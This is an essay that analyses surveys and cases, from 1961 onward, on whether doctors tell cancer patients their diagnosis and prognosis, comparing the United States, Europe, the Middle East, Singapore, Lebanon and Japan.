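The psychiatrist Donald Oken ran the 1961 survey. In a questionnaire, he asked doctors what they preferred to do, what they based their policy on, and whether research might change it. The doctors' main concern was to keep up the patient's hope. Even the few who told patients the diagnosis often avoided the words "cancer" and "malignancy".

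In 1977 Novack, Plumer and colleagues sent the same questionnaire to 699 members of a university hospital's medical staff. Their paper, *Changes in Physicians' Attitudes Toward Telling the Cancer Patient* (1979), called the result "a complete reversal of attitude". All 264 doctors who replied also agreed that patients have a right to know their diagnosis, according to Brown, Butow and colleagues (1999), in *Promoting patient participation in the cancer consultation*.

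The comparison is weaker than people who quote it usually admit, because the two surveys took place at different hospitals. *Cancer, Ethical Issues Related to Diagnosis and Treatment* wrongly places both at the same Chicago hospital. Doctors at a university hospital may have been readier to tell patients all along. In the three earlier surveys (Philadelphia, the large survey of 1960 and Michael Reese), the share of doctors in favour of telling patients ranged from about 10% to 31%. The questions differed, so this range is only a rough guide to how much the choice of hospital could matter, but differences of that size could not account for a gap of almost ninety points.

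The low response rate is more troubling. Only 38% of the staff replied in 1977, and doctors who still hid diagnoses may have been the least likely to respond. But even if all 435 who did not reply preferred concealment, about 256 of the 699 doctors, or 37%, would still have preferred to tell patients the diagnosis, against about 10% in Chicago. Assuming that Oken's doctors were typical of their own hospital, non-response could have greatly exaggerated the change but could not account for all of it.

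Both teams also asked doctors about their policy but did not watch them talk to patients. A doctor who hid diagnoses in 1977 may have been embarrassed to admit it. But nine out of ten doctors in 1961 had not been, so what doctors considered respectable had at least changed. Their conduct seems to have followed. In 2001 Lamont and Christakis wrote in *Prognostic Disclosure to Patients with Cancer near the End of Life* that almost all cancer patients learned their diagnosis.

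### Opposite lessons from experience

Doctors who hid the diagnosis in 1961 and doctors who disclosed it in 1977 both gave clinical experience as the main reason for their policy.

The doctors of 1961 and those of 1977 could both have been right about whether to tell patients they had cancer. If cancer in 1961 usually meant a death that nobody could delay, knowing the diagnosis may have done patients little good. By 1977, a patient who knew might cooperate with treatment that could save him. The same duty to benefit patients would then have justified opposite policies because the facts had changed.

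Answers to Oken's other questions suggested that the doctors had settled on concealment for emotional and personal reasons, before they had the experience with patients that they cited to justify it. Novack and colleagues thought the same of the doctors who favoured telling patients, and attributed their policies to "emotion-laden personal conviction".

Some of Oken's contemporaries also had extensive experience, and it had led them to the opposite conclusion. Hoerr's *Thoughts on What to Tell the Patient with Cancer* (1963) drew on about a thousand cancer patients he had seen as a surgeon at the Cleveland Clinic. Families often feared that a patient who heard the diagnosis would kill himself, but Hoerr knew of no case where this had happened. Patients whom other doctors had not informed were almost always grateful for his frank answers. He had heard a distinguished internist teach that doctors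 should never tell a patient he has cancer, and could only suppose that the internist had treated few cancer patients, all with advanced disease.

Experience could mislead even careful doctors about whether to tell patients they had cancer. A doctor who never tells sees few patients who have coped well with the news, and remembers the ones who found out and took it badly. One of the Philadelphia doctors described a man who had seemed healthy until he learned his diagnosis, then lost interest in life, declined quickly and died, though the cancer could have caused the same decline without the news. A doctor who always tells sees most of his patients adjust, but never learns which of them would have been happier not knowing. To find out which policy was better, someone would have had to follow similar patients under both.

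A serious difficulty with beneficence as a guide is that a doctor acting for a patient's good has to know what is good for her. If nobody measures the results, he is likely to adopt the view of his teachers and colleagues, and then to believe that experience confirms it. Deferring to her wishes requires less knowledge, because he can ask her what she wants. Several surveys in the 1950s had already found that most patients wanted the truth.

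The doctors surveyed in 1977 were also less willing than those Oken surveyed to change their policy or let research sway them. They may have been right to tell patients they had cancer, but they held the new policy at least as dogmatically as their predecessors had held the old one. A conviction that does not depend on research results could easily have been different, but once most doctors share it, contrary results will not easily change it.

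### What changed doctors' minds

Shutzberg warns that the causes of paternalism's decline are notoriously hard to identify and tricky to distinguish from the decline's effects. Brown and colleagues list four explanations that others have proposed: fear of lawsuits, new guidelines, better treatments, and a change in public opinion about patients' rights. Aljubran adds the Nuremberg trials and doctors' growing recognition that patients follow treatment better when they understand it.

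Lawsuits are a poor explanation for the shift toward telling patients, since none of the few consent cases that LSU Law Center describes required doctors to name the disease. Doctors can fear lawsuits more than the law warrants, and Hoerr was already warning in 1963 that a doctor who lied to a man with business responsibilities risked "legal retribution". But *Salgo* and *Natanson* both came before Oken's survey, and the doctors he surveyed still preferred concealment.

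Guidelines from the main professional body, the American Medical Association, came too late to explain the change. The association's code contained nothing about dealing honestly with patients until 1980, according to Saint Joseph's University's *Truth-Telling in Medicine*. By then the doctors in the second survey had already changed their policy.

Research scandals don't explain the change much better. The Nuremberg judgment was fourteen years old when Oken published, and it had made no visible difference to what the doctors he surveyed told cancer patients. The timing of the American scandals fits better, but they were about experiments rather than diagnosis. They may have made patients trust doctors less and ask more questions, though direct evidence of this is hard to find.

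Patients' wishes cannot explain the change on their own, because most patients already wanted to know when most doctors were refusing to tell them. Among the general public, support for telling patients was lower, perhaps because the question was about "a person" with cancer rather than the respondent, and that support did not grow between 1948 and 1962. It may have grown later. Annas reports a 1982 national survey in which 96% of Americans wanted to know if they had cancer. *Talking to patients about cancer*, an editorial in the British Medical Journal, describes medical practice as gradually changing to meet patients' needs. This still leaves unexplained why doctors began to count patients' wishes as a reason to tell, after ignoring them for so long.

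The most natural explanation for the change is the influence of the civil rights, women's and consumer movements. They were strongest between the two surveys, and I.M. Matters (2008), a publication of the American College of Physicians, also dates greater public insistence on patients' rights to the 1970s. If these movements had persuaded doctors, we would expect doctors to say that patients have a right to know, and in 1977 all those surveyed did. But this evidence is circumstantial, and when the doctors explained their own policy, they mentioned experience and training.

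Better treatment gave doctors a reason to tell patients they had cancer that did not depend on patients' rights. Hoerr mentions a working man who had to be persuaded to let surgeons amputate his arm, which would have been hard without telling him why. Treatment also made the diagnosis harder to hide. Hoerr thought that only a dull patient would fail to guess what repeated trips to the radiotherapy department meant. He once removed a stomach cancer from an industrialist whose wife had made him promise not to tell her husband. The man learned the diagnosis when his own company's insurance form crossed his desk, and he asked Hoerr why he had lied. Hoerr never again let a family make him promise to hide a diagnosis.

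But better treatments do not explain why doctors would tell patients they could not cure about their diagnosis. They also do not explain why doctors in some other rich countries, with much the same treatments, kept telling the family first for decades.

Training probably explains how the new policy spread, but not where it came from. The doctors of 1977 put more emphasis on medical school and hospital training than Oken's had. A professor who changes his mind can pass the new policy on to hundreds of students who never learn the old one. But younger doctors could hardly have produced the whole change in sixteen years. If a medical career lasts forty years, about two-fifths of doctors in 1977 had started since 1961. Even if all of them had favoured telling patients, only 46% of doctors would have done so unless some older doctors had changed their minds. This calculation is crude, because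 a university hospital has more than its share of young doctors, but it suggests that many older doctors did change their minds, as one would expect when a self-enforcing norm breaks down.

The scandals and the particular lawsuits were accidents that a few people could have prevented by acting differently. The improvement of cancer treatment and patients' wish to know were lasting conditions that no single event could have removed. The rights movements are harder to classify, because even if they had failed, a richer and better educated public might eventually have challenged doctors. Since the accidental causes fit the evidence worst, the move towards telling patients their diagnosis was probably less contingent than its speed suggests. Its timing was more contingent, because Hoerr had all the evidence he needed by 1963 and other doctors could have had it too.

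### Telling the diagnosis but not the prognosis

Some doctors openly rejected the new policy. Three months after Novack's results appeared, Lipkin (1979) argued in *On Telling Patients the Truth*, a Newsweek essay, that a doctor cannot convey the whole truth to a frightened patient who knows little about the body. The word "cancer" covers diseases with cure rates from 99% to below 1%, and one patient hears a death sentence where another hears something curable. This is a good argument for explaining carefully, but it does not justify saying anything false, since, as Gisborne had pointed out, a doctor can say little and still be truthful.

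Lipkin also described a distinguished philosopher who wanted to know the truth about his illness unless it was cancer, which he had watched slowly kill his mother, and the illness turned out to be cancer. If Lipkin kept quiet, he was deferring to the patient's clear wish, and a rule of telling everyone everything would have been worse. But Lipkin wanted doctors to have more discretion than this. He thought the crucial question about a deception was whether the doctor meant it to benefit the patient or himself. Percival's lies would all pass that test, as would those of any doctor in 1961 who believed that the truth was harmful.

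Doctors who had accepted the new policy often told patients their diagnosis but not their prognosis. In the 1982 survey that Annas reports, 85% of Americans wanted a realistic estimate of how long they had to live if they had a cancer that usually kills within a year. Only 13% of the doctors surveyed said they would give a straight statistical prognosis to a patient with advanced lung cancer. Another 28% said they would tell the patient that they couldn't predict how long he or she would live, but would stress that people usually live no longer than a year.

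The law did not force doctors to disclose more. Miklos Arato's doctors never told him the survival statistics for his pancreatic cancer. He had not asked how long he would live, and they feared that the figures would destroy his hope. After he died, his family sued, and the California Supreme Court ruled for the doctors. Tomori and colleagues see the case as a return to paternalism. His doctors inferred from his silence that he did not want to know, when they could have asked him.

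Lamont and Christakis studied what doctors would say when patients asked how long they had to live. In 1996 they telephoned the doctors of 326 cancer patients who had just entered hospice care in Chicago. They first asked each doctor for his best estimate of how long the patient would live. About twenty questions later, they asked what he would say if the patient or the family insisted on a figure. Among the 300 patients for whom both answers could be compared, the doctors would have given their honest estimate to 37%, no estimate to 23%, and a different estimate to 40%. About seven in ten of the different estimates were longer than the honest ones, and the rest were shorter.

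The doctors reported what they intended to say, and nobody observed the conversations. The patients were also unusual, since their doctors had already sent them to a hospice. But the doctors were answering a question about patients who insisted on an estimate, so they could not say that nobody had asked. They also had an estimate to share, since they had just given one to the researchers. Doctors who were less confident in their estimates were more likely to withhold them, and so were the most experienced doctors.

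The doctors also misjudged how long their patients would live by much more than they intended to mislead them. Their median private estimate was 75 days and the median estimate they would have given patients was 90, but median survival was 26 days. Even if the doctors had shared their private estimates, most of these patients would have expected far more time than they had.

Many patients remain badly misinformed. Medical Brief cites a study of people aged seventy or over who were receiving treatment for incurable cancer. Of these, 41% expected to live more than five years, but only 10% of their oncologists agreed. Nearly 60% thought their cancer might go away and never return. Their doctors may have told them otherwise, since patients can mishear bad news or refuse to believe it. Outright lying seems less common than it was. HealthWorks Collective describes a survey of about 1,800 doctors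 in which about 10% admitted telling a patient something false.

Doctors became more open about diagnosis than about prognosis, which is some evidence about why they changed. A doctor who wants a patient to accept treatment has good reason to tell her that she has cancer, but a frank prognosis might lead her to refuse. If doctors had changed mainly out of respect for her right to decide, they should have become equally open about both. This evidence is not decisive, because a prognosis is less certain than a diagnosis and harder to say aloud, but patients need a prognosis to choose. Lamont and Christakis cite a study of 917 people with advanced cancer in which those who were too optimistic about their survival often asked for treatments that most doctors would have considered futile.

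## Telling cancer patients in Europe, the Middle East and Singapore

### Norway, Italy and Greece

By 1977 nearly all the American doctors who answered Novack and colleagues' questionnaire preferred to tell patients that they had cancer. In much of Europe doctors still told the family instead. *Psychosocial issues* (Holland, Geary and colleagues, 1987) provides the best early comparison. It reports a 1984 survey of members of the International Psycho-Oncology Society, to which ninety people from twenty countries replied. Oncologists estimated that fewer than 40% of their colleagues used the word "cancer" with patients in France, Hungary, Italy, Portugal, Spain, Japan, Panama and "Africa", but more than 80% did in Austria, Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland. Doctors who avoided the word spoke of a growth, an inflammation, a blood disease or "unclean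 tissue". Most doctors in every country told the family, but countries differed in whether doctors also told the patient.

About 90% of the respondents reported a trend towards telling patients. They attributed it to patients knowing and expecting more, and to doctors becoming more comfortable with the word "cancer". These are the respondents' estimates about their colleagues, and each country had four or five respondents on average. People who join a society for the psychology of cancer probably favour openness, and may have seen the trend they hoped for. But the gap between the two groups of countries is too wide to dismiss, and later surveys of doctors in Norway and Italy are consistent with it.

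Loge, Kaasa and colleagues surveyed a random sample of 1,467 Norwegian doctors for *Attitudes toward informing the cancer patient* (1996). Of the 990 who replied, 81% preferred to give patients full information about the diagnosis. Even if everyone who did not reply disagreed, about 55% of the sample would still have preferred full information. Doctors who had treated many cancer patients in the previous year held much the same views on disclosure as those who had treated none. This casts some doubt on the explanation given by the American doctors who attributed their policies, whatever they were, to clinical experience.

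Italian doctors had a written rule that allowed concealment. Antonella Surbone, an oncologist who had worked in Italy and the United States, described it in a 1992 letter reprinted in Lagay's *Truth Telling to the Patient* (1999). As a medical student in Turin in the late 1970s, she learned that a doctor could hide a serious or lethal prognosis "from the patient, but not from the family". Percival had recommended nearly the same thing in 1803. In 1983, during Surbone's specialist training, doctors told a dying businessman that he had gastritis and a divorced mother with advanced breast cancer that she had arthritis. Surbone believed that both at least suspected the truth. The businessman left his finances unsettled, and the mother tried secretly but failed to find a way to provide for her four children.

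Surbone nevertheless thought the Italian approach was ethical in its own setting. She wrote that Italians often equate autonomy with isolation, because frightening facts that a patient cannot make sense of only leave her alone with them. She wanted Italians to learn from the Americans without copying them. But it is hard to defend concealment on these grounds, because Italians disagreed among themselves. In a 1986 national survey for public television, they divided about equally on whether doctors should tell the truth, so a doctor who followed the custom without asking would have gone against the wishes of many patients.

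The 1989 version of the Italian medical profession's code obliged doctors to inform patients and answer every question clearly, but still let them withhold a grave prognosis if they told the family. Since 1998 doctors have had a duty to inform the patient and to respect her privacy, which can mean keeping the news from her relatives.

Practice lagged behind. Surbone cites a 1991 study of 1,171 women with operable breast cancer, of whom only 47% reported being told they had cancer. She wondered how the others could have taken part in choosing between losing a breast and keeping most of it. Grassi, Giraldi and colleagues, in *Physicians' attitudes to and problems with truth-telling to cancer patients*, later questioned 675 doctors in Udine, in north-east Italy. About 45% thought that doctors should always tell patients the diagnosis, but only 25% always did so. The comparison with Norway's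 81% is rough, because this was a convenience sample and "always" is a strict standard.

Italian patients now seem to want the truth. Bongelli, Bertolazzi and colleagues surveyed 383 people with blood cancers in 2021 for *Italian onco-haematological patients' preferences in bad news communication*, and 93% had preferred always to know the truth during their illness. But the researchers recruited them through Facebook groups for people with these diseases, so the survey missed patients whose families had hidden the diagnosis from them. The patients' views on how doctors should tell the diagnosis are more informative. Half thought doctors should always tell it in full, and the other half thought doctors should always tell it, but in a way that suits the patient.

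In Greece, what doctors did differed sharply from what they endorsed. A 2005 medical code gave patients a right to full information. According to *The recent code of medical deontology, the cancer patient informing process* (2008), it was the first in the country to require doctors to inform the patient and nobody else. Four years after the code, Tsoussis, Papadogiorgaki and colleagues surveyed 132 doctors and 123 nurses at five general hospitals in Crete (*Disclosure of cancer diagnosis*, 2013). Of these, 89% called information a patient's right and 64% thought the patient should know the whole truth. Yet 90% would avoid the word "cancer", and only 39% would confirm the diagnosis to a patient who asked directly. They had informed about one in ten of their new cancer patients.

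That last figure exaggerates the gap, because Greek rules do not allow nurses to give the diagnosis, and some of the doctors may have left it to an oncologist. The answers to the direct question are harder to excuse. Another 11% would have told the patient that the diagnosis was unlikely or wrong. Among the ninety people who gave reasons for not informing patients, 15% cited objections from relatives and 17% fear of doing harm, but only 9% said that the patient did not want to know.

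### Doctors, relatives and patients in the Middle East

Aljubran describes a 1984 survey at a specialist hospital in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, in which 16% of patients had been told they had "cancer" and 34% that they had a "tumour", while doctors had told 69% of the people accompanying them that it was cancer. About ten years later, 75% of 249 Saudi doctors preferred to talk to close relatives rather than the patient. In a 2008 study of 321 doctors, 67% would tell a patient with incurable cancer rather than the family, and 56% would tell the patient even if the family objected. Fewer of the people attending the hospitals supported these choices (51% and 49%). At one hospital in the Eastern Province, 113 of 114 patients wanted to know everything.

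The newest figures are in *Disclosure of gynecological cancer diagnosis* (2026), for which Malli, Al-Jifree and colleagues questioned more than 700 people in Jeddah between 2019 and 2021.

| Should the doctor... | Patients and relatives | Public | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| tell the patient she has cancer? | 84% | 91% | 99% |
| tell her of a possible poor prognosis? | 36% | 25% | 7% |
| tell her that treatment has failed? | 61% | 53% | 94% |
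| withhold information if a relative asks? | 43% | 28% | 11% |
| involve her in discussions of treatment? | 66% | 77% | 84% |

The researchers call the first group cancer patients, but the study was about gynaecological cancer and 74 of the group's 203 members were men. The group evidently includes the relatives, who outnumbered the patients, so we can't tell from its answers what the women themselves wanted. The doctors' answers are also odd, because nearly all would report that treatment had failed but hardly any would mention a poor prognosis. Perhaps they took "possible" to mean speculation. Still, doctors in Jeddah are now much less willing than families to hide a diagnosis, whereas in Chicago in 1961 it was the doctors who insisted on hiding it.

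Iranian studies do distinguish patients' views from their relatives'. *Attitudes toward Telling the Truth to Cancer Patients in Iran* (Karimi Rozveh, Nabi Amjad and colleagues, 2017) reviewed twenty-one of them. In the largest, a national survey of 1,226 patients, most wanted to know their diagnosis and share in decisions, but only 47% knew their diagnosis. In a survey of 155 relatives, most opposed telling the patient, usually because they thought the patient was too frail. Doctors' answers varied with the question. In one small study, 90% favoured telling patients at an early stage, but in another, only 20% agreed that patients should learn both the diagnosis and that the illness was terminal. Doctors and nurses described the family as the main obstacle to telling patients.

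Relatives who object to telling patients may be right that it harms them. Among 142 Iranian patients with cancers of the digestive system, those who knew their diagnosis scored higher for anxiety (9.1 against 6.3) and for depression than those who did not. This is better evidence than the anecdotes behind the older case for concealment. But patients were not randomly assigned to be told, and those who knew may have been sicker or had harsher treatment. A study of 129 people with lung cancer found no significant difference in overall quality of life between those who knew and those who did not. Even if knowing does make patients more anxious, most of those surveyed wanted to know.

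The disagreement between patients and relatives also weakens the idea that family-led consent simply expresses what people in these countries want. Someone may want to hear her own diagnosis and still want to shield her mother from a similar one. Aljubran explains that Saudi relatives feel a religious and family duty to take over a sick person's burdens, and that many patients, older women especially, gladly hand decisions to their sons. Those women have chosen to delegate, unlike a patient whose sons ask the doctor to keep quiet before she has heard anything. Aljubran advises doctors to tell the family early if it wishes, but to warn relatives that a patient who asks for the truth will be told.

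Middle Eastern countries do not share a single norm on telling patients they have cancer. In *Truth-telling and cancer diagnoses*, Rodriguez Del Pozo, Fins and colleagues asked 131 doctors in Qatar questions modelled on the 1961 Chicago survey. Nearly 90% said they would tell patients the diagnosis, almost the reverse of the Chicago result. *Attitudes of Physicians in Jordan Towards Non-Disclosure of Health Information* reports that most doctors surveyed believed all patients have a right to know, but only a minority were always truthful. Practice in Jordan varied even within one hospital.

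### Old and young patients in Singapore

In Singapore the norm depends on the patient's age. Pang, Ho and Lee (2013), in *Cancer physicians' attitude towards treatment of the elderly cancer patient*, gave questionnaires to 150 cancer doctors in 2011, and 57 returned them. Of those who responded, 9% would give the diagnosis directly to an older patient, compared with 61% for a younger one. For the older patient, 54% would tell the family first and 37% would tell patient and family together. None would tell only the family.

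With so few replies, the exact percentages are unreliable, but a gap of fifty points between two patients of the same doctors is hard to attribute to chance. Differences in training, hospitals, law or drugs might explain a gap between countries, but they cannot explain this one, because they were the same for both patients. Most of the doctors were also relatively new to the field, with about two-thirds having practised in it for five years or less.

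The doctors cited the family's wishes (84%) more often than worries that the patient could not accept the diagnosis (55%) or understand it (42%) as reasons for not telling older patients. Pang and colleagues point to older people's circumstances in Singapore. Four-fifths had not reached secondary education, most lived with a spouse or children, and 63% depended on their children for most of their income. Many spoke only a Chinese dialect, Malay or Tamil, which their doctor might not speak well. Relatives who translate and pay the bill will have a large say, whatever theory of consent anyone holds.

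If that is the main cause, the practice should fade as better educated and more independent people grow old. If Singaporeans instead think that children ought to take charge when their parents are old, the practice will survive, and today's younger patients will experience it when they are old themselves. We can't tell from a single survey which explanation is right.

The difference also matters for treatment. In a hypothetical case of early breast cancer, almost 80% of the doctors would give an older woman hormone drugs without chemotherapy, and none would do this for a younger woman. Gentler treatment can be medically justified, but 37% of the doctors thought older patients often received too little treatment. A woman who hears about her illness after her family has discussed it with the doctor would find it hard to object.

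### Teaching the norm in Beirut

Research in Lebanon can help show whether doctors learn disclosure at medical school. The American University of Beirut teaches in English to American curricular standards, and in 1994 it introduced an ethics course that contrasts paternalism with autonomy. *Changes in attitudes regarding cancer disclosure among medical students* (Hamadeh and Adib, 2001) measured attitudes in one class repeatedly between its first and fourth years, and the students took the course in their third. Following the same students is better than comparing different classes, but these students also moved from lectures to the wards during those years, so any change could have come as easily from meeting patients and senior doctors as from the course.

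What happens to doctors after training may be a better test of how well the norm takes hold. *Cancer truth disclosure by Lebanese doctors*, an earlier survey by the same researchers, found that 47% of 212 doctors in Beirut would usually tell a patient that he had cancer. Where they had trained made no difference. This counts against the idea that doctors simply imitate what they saw in training, but less than it seems to, because a doctor who had trained in France, for example, might have learned to conceal the diagnosis there. Most of the Beirut doctors were open to changing their policy, unlike the American doctors of 1977.

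*Truth Disclosure to Cancer Patients* (2015) found that 69% of 500 Beirut doctors preferred to tell the full truth. In the earlier survey, the doctors who told patients had tended to be more experienced. Now they were younger, and most credited their medical education as well as experience. This is what one would expect if medical schools had begun to teach the norm successfully. But doctors' preferences may be a poor guide to what they do. *Revealing a Cancer Diagnosis to Patients* (Farhat, Othman and colleagues, 2015) found that 83% of doctors at two hospitals favoured telling patients, as did 82% of patients, but only 14% of the doctors said that they told patients themselves. Families generally opposed telling the patient.

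Feghali, El Semesmani and colleagues interviewed four senior oncologists in Beirut in 2017 for *Disclosure of Diagnosis and Prognosis to Cancer Patients in Traditional Societies*, and the interviews help explain the gap. Those who had trained abroad had learned that disclosure was mandatory, but they did not always teach this to their own trainees, because of what they called the "peculiarities of the region". One sometimes called cancer a "severe inflammation". A 2004 Lebanese law gives patients a right to full information, while allowing gradual disclosure where the news would do harm, but none of the oncologists knew of any legal duty to disclose. Doctors can evidently learn the norm abroad and approve of it, yet still drop it at home when families expect something else.

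### Whether the norm spread by copying

Some of the change certainly came through Western training. Surbone brought American habits back to Pisa, and *Overcoming cultural barriers to giving bad news* (Grassi, 2009) describes workshops that adapted standard communication courses for fifty-seven senior Italian doctors, many of whom later organised their own. The curriculum in Beirut was imported, and Tsoussis and colleagues explicitly expected Greece to move towards a Western model. The agreement among these countries is therefore weaker evidence of convergence than it would be if each had changed independently.

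But contact with countries that disclosed was not enough to cause the change. French and Italian doctors could read the same journals as Norwegian ones, and in 1984 they still kept the word "cancer" from patients. Better treatment was not enough either, since all three countries had it. The patients' situation seems to matter too. Younger patients in Singapore are more likely to hear the diagnosis first, younger Italians object more strongly to concealment, and the Beirut oncologists noticed that younger patients asked to be told more. Education and independence from relatives would produce this pattern in each country without any copying. But foreign films and the internet also reach the young first, and their influence would produce the same pattern.

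The strongest evidence against pure imitation is that Iranian and Saudi patients wanted to know their diagnosis when many of their doctors were still telling the family instead. American patients were in the same position in the 1950s. Few of the Iranian and Saudi patients can have learned to want this from studying medical ethics. There is also no clear return to concealment in any of these countries, although only Saudi Arabia and Lebanon have surveys far enough apart to reveal one, and the Saudi surveys asked different questions.

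But a patient's wish to know her diagnosis does not imply that she should hear it before her family does, or that she should have the last word on treatment. The rule that doctors must tell the patient first looks more like one adopted from abroad, and doctors in Crete, Beirut and Singapore often did not follow it, even where they accepted that patients should know.

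## Japan: from telling the family to telling the patient

In the 1984 survey by Holland and colleagues, Japan was among the countries where most oncologists reportedly avoided the word "cancer" with patients. Japanese doctors have become much more open since then. Courts, a government ministry and several research teams recorded parts of the change, so Japan is a good case for examining whether patients who are told more also get to make the final decision about treatment.

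### Relatives first

Until the 1980s, a Japanese doctor who found an advanced cancer normally told the patient's relatives rather than the patient. The relatives decided whether she should know, and the doctor rarely overruled them. They often decided against it, and the doctor then told her she had a milder illness that would explain the treatment, such as gallstones. Powell (2006), in *Cultural context in medical ethics*, points out that doctors did this even when the patient was able to make decisions. Doctors hid other conditions too. Some referred patients to a psychiatrist whom they called an "insomnia specialist", and only 7% of psychiatrists in one study always told patients with schizophrenia their diagnosis.

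Doctors went to the family because they believed relatives could best judge how much the patient would understand and what would be good for her. They also feared the news would traumatise her. The bioethicist Akira Akabayashi gives these reasons in *Bioethics Across the Globe* (2020). *Psychological process from hospitalization to death among uninformed terminal liver cancer patients* (Maeda, Hagihara and colleagues, 2006) adds that doctors doubted they had the training to look after a patient who became depressed, and that neither they nor the relatives wanted the responsibility if telling her went badly. Little research supported the fear of harm. *Disclosure of cancer diagnosis and prognosis* (Miyata, Tachimori and colleagues, 2004) cites several studies that found no link between telling patients and psychological harm.

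Critics often blame doctors' high status for the practice of concealing diagnoses from patients. Powell answers with the case of Emperor Hirohito, whom many Japanese had once revered as a living god. When he fell ill with cancer in 1988, his doctors did not explicitly tell him. This is good evidence that doctors who concealed a diagnosis did not necessarily look down on the patient, but not that they were following the patient's wishes, since people can be paternalistic towards those they revere.

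The surgeon Fumio Yamazaki, who wrote a best-selling book in favour of telling some dying patients the truth, described a case that went badly. An elderly woman in great pain repeatedly demanded to know what was wrong. He told her, without using the word "cancer", while her daughter-in-law held her. She did not speak to him or the nurses for twenty-four hours, and he could not tell whether she was in shock or furious that people she trusted had deceived her. Her eldest son attacked him for breaking a promise to the family, but the woman had made no such promise and had clearly asked to be told.

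### A woman who did not want to know

In 1999 Akabayashi, Michael Fetters and Todd Elwyn published the case that best supports the older practice. In the late 1980s a woman of sixty-two came to a Tokyo hospital with a fever and severe back pain. Scans and blood tests showed gall bladder cancer that had spread to her liver and back. Her doctors expected her to live less than three months and could offer only pain relief. They told her husband and son, who talked it over with her daughter. The family asked the doctors not to tell her, explaining that while she was healthy she had said she would not want to know if she developed cancer.

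Treatment controlled her fever and pain, and she was competent to take part in decisions, though a little withdrawn. With her family present, the doctor told her, "You don't have any cancer yet", and added that without treatment her illness would turn into cancer. She asked for no details. She died four months later, apparently without physical pain, and the doctor never explicitly discussed the diagnosis with her.

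Akabayashi concludes that the doctor respected the patient's autonomy. She had stated her wish in advance, he honoured it by explaining her condition only vaguely, and she could have questioned him but chose not to. If the family reported her wish accurately, he was right not to force the diagnosis on her, just as Lipkin could reasonably keep quiet with the philosopher who did not want to hear about cancer.

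The rest of the defence is weaker. The doctors told her husband and son before anyone mentioned her wish, so the wish cannot explain why they went to the family first. The doctors knew of her wish only from the relatives who wanted them to keep quiet. What the doctor told her was also false rather than vague, and perhaps she asked nothing because she believed him.

He could have asked her how much she wanted to know. Powell objects that even this question may offend people who expect painful things to be left unsaid. It may also reveal that the news is bad. A cancer centre in Ibaraki, north-east of Tokyo, avoided both problems. From 1995 it asked every new outpatient whether they would want to be told if they had cancer, according to Takanami (2002), in *Cancer Disclosure from Recent Medical Malpractice Cases in Japan*. A patient may change her mind after answering, but her doctor no longer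 has to rely on her family's memory.

Akabayashi and his co-authors later developed a general defence of what they call the family-facilitated approach, in which relatives whom the patient has not appointed talk to the doctor and often choose the treatment. They argue that the patient consents tacitly, provided that her family is trustworthy and she sees herself more as part of it than as a separate individual. They apply this to a 74-year-old American woman with cancer in her liver, whose children insisted that nobody tell her. She was alert, was close to her children and asked no questions, so they infer that she was willing to let her children decide. But a patient who does not suspect cancer has little reason to ask about it, and her doctor had a policy of never telling patients who did not ask.

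The philosopher Laura Specker Sullivan objects that nobody can tell whether the approach rules out coercion without looking more closely at how families and doctors make these decisions. Akabayashi and Nakazawa (2022) reply in *Autonomy in Japan* that it minimises the doctor's paternalism and respects the patient's preferences. It does so when the patient really prefers to leave things to her family, but the doctor has not found out whether she does.

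### Who should hear first

Surveys can at least show what people say they prefer. *Ethical decision making and patient autonomy* (Ruhnke and colleagues, 2000) reports how 273 doctors and 58 patients around Tokyo, and 98 doctors and 55 patients around Stanford, California, responded to seven imaginary cases. Most of the Americans thought that doctors should tell a patient about an incurable cancer before telling the family. Most of the Japanese doctors and patients thought that the family should hear first. Most of the Japanese would even have told the family of a patient with HIV against the patient's wishes, perhaps because they were thinking of the risk of infection.

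Yet when the patient, the family and the doctor disagreed, all four groups generally gave most weight to the patient, less to the family and least to the doctor. The Japanese and the Americans shared this order but differed in how much weight they gave each. The patient samples were small, and people who live near Stanford may not be typical Americans, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

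In October 2002, Miyata and colleagues posted a questionnaire to 443 voters in their forties and fifties in one ward of Tokyo, asking them to imagine that they themselves had been found to have terminal cancer. Of the 246 who replied, about 85% wanted the full diagnosis and only 3% wanted to hear nothing. Fewer (32%) wanted a full account of how long they had to live without delay, while half wanted only a general idea. More than half (55%) wanted to hear before their family did, a third wanted to hear together with them, and only about 11% wanted the family to hear first.

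This seems to contradict the answers that Ruhnke and colleagues received only a few years earlier. The two surveys sampled different people, but they also asked different questions, one about a patient and the other about the respondent. Japanese surveys in the 1990s repeatedly found that people wanted to be told if they had cancer but did not want a relative with cancer to be told. Fetters calls this the cancer disclosure paradox. If a husband and wife both feel this way, each will ask the doctor to hide a diagnosis that the other would want to know. A doctor who lets relatives decide will then go against the wishes of many patients, even when their families mean well.

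The Tokyo survey also covered whether people would let someone else decide. According to its abstract, 70% of those who wanted full disclosure without delay would follow a doctor's decision, and 66% would follow their family's. The abstract appears to have this backwards. Only about 70 people wanted everything at once, while the percentages imply a group of about 170, which is roughly the number who did *not* ask for it. So it seems that most people who would rather hear less, or hear it later, would accept being told everything immediately if their doctor or family thought it best. Far fewer people would accept a decision to withhold the truth from them, whether a doctor made it (26.5%) or a relative did (35.3%).

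### What the courts required

Japanese courts long let doctors decide what to tell patients. In 1983 a Nagoya court considered a complaint that a doctor's careless remark had let a man with lung cancer discover his diagnosis. The court held that the doctor was the one to judge what the patient should be told.

The first cancer disclosure case to reach the Supreme Court also began in 1983. A nurse went to hospital with stomach pain, and the doctor who examined her in March strongly suspected advanced gall bladder cancer, but he told her she had gallstones and needed surgery. She had a trip planned and work to do, so she put off going into hospital, then cancelled her appointment. She got worse in June, learned at another hospital that it was cancer, and died in December. Her husband and children sued, and in 1995 the court ruled for the hospital.

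The ruling was narrower than people sometimes suggest. As Uchida and Okada explain in *Developments in 1995*, the court relied on what doctors usually did in 1983. It also noted that the hospital had examined her only twice, that the cancer was still only a suspicion, and that the doctor had intended to tell her family once she was in hospital. Uchida and Okada approve of the result because she freely chose not to cooperate. But she chose to postpone treatment for gallstones, without being told that she might have cancer. The lie was meant to spare her distress, and it may have deprived her of whatever chance of treatment she had. Powell reports that the court urged doctors to choose false diagnoses as urgent as the true ones, which would have prevented the delay but still deceived the patient.

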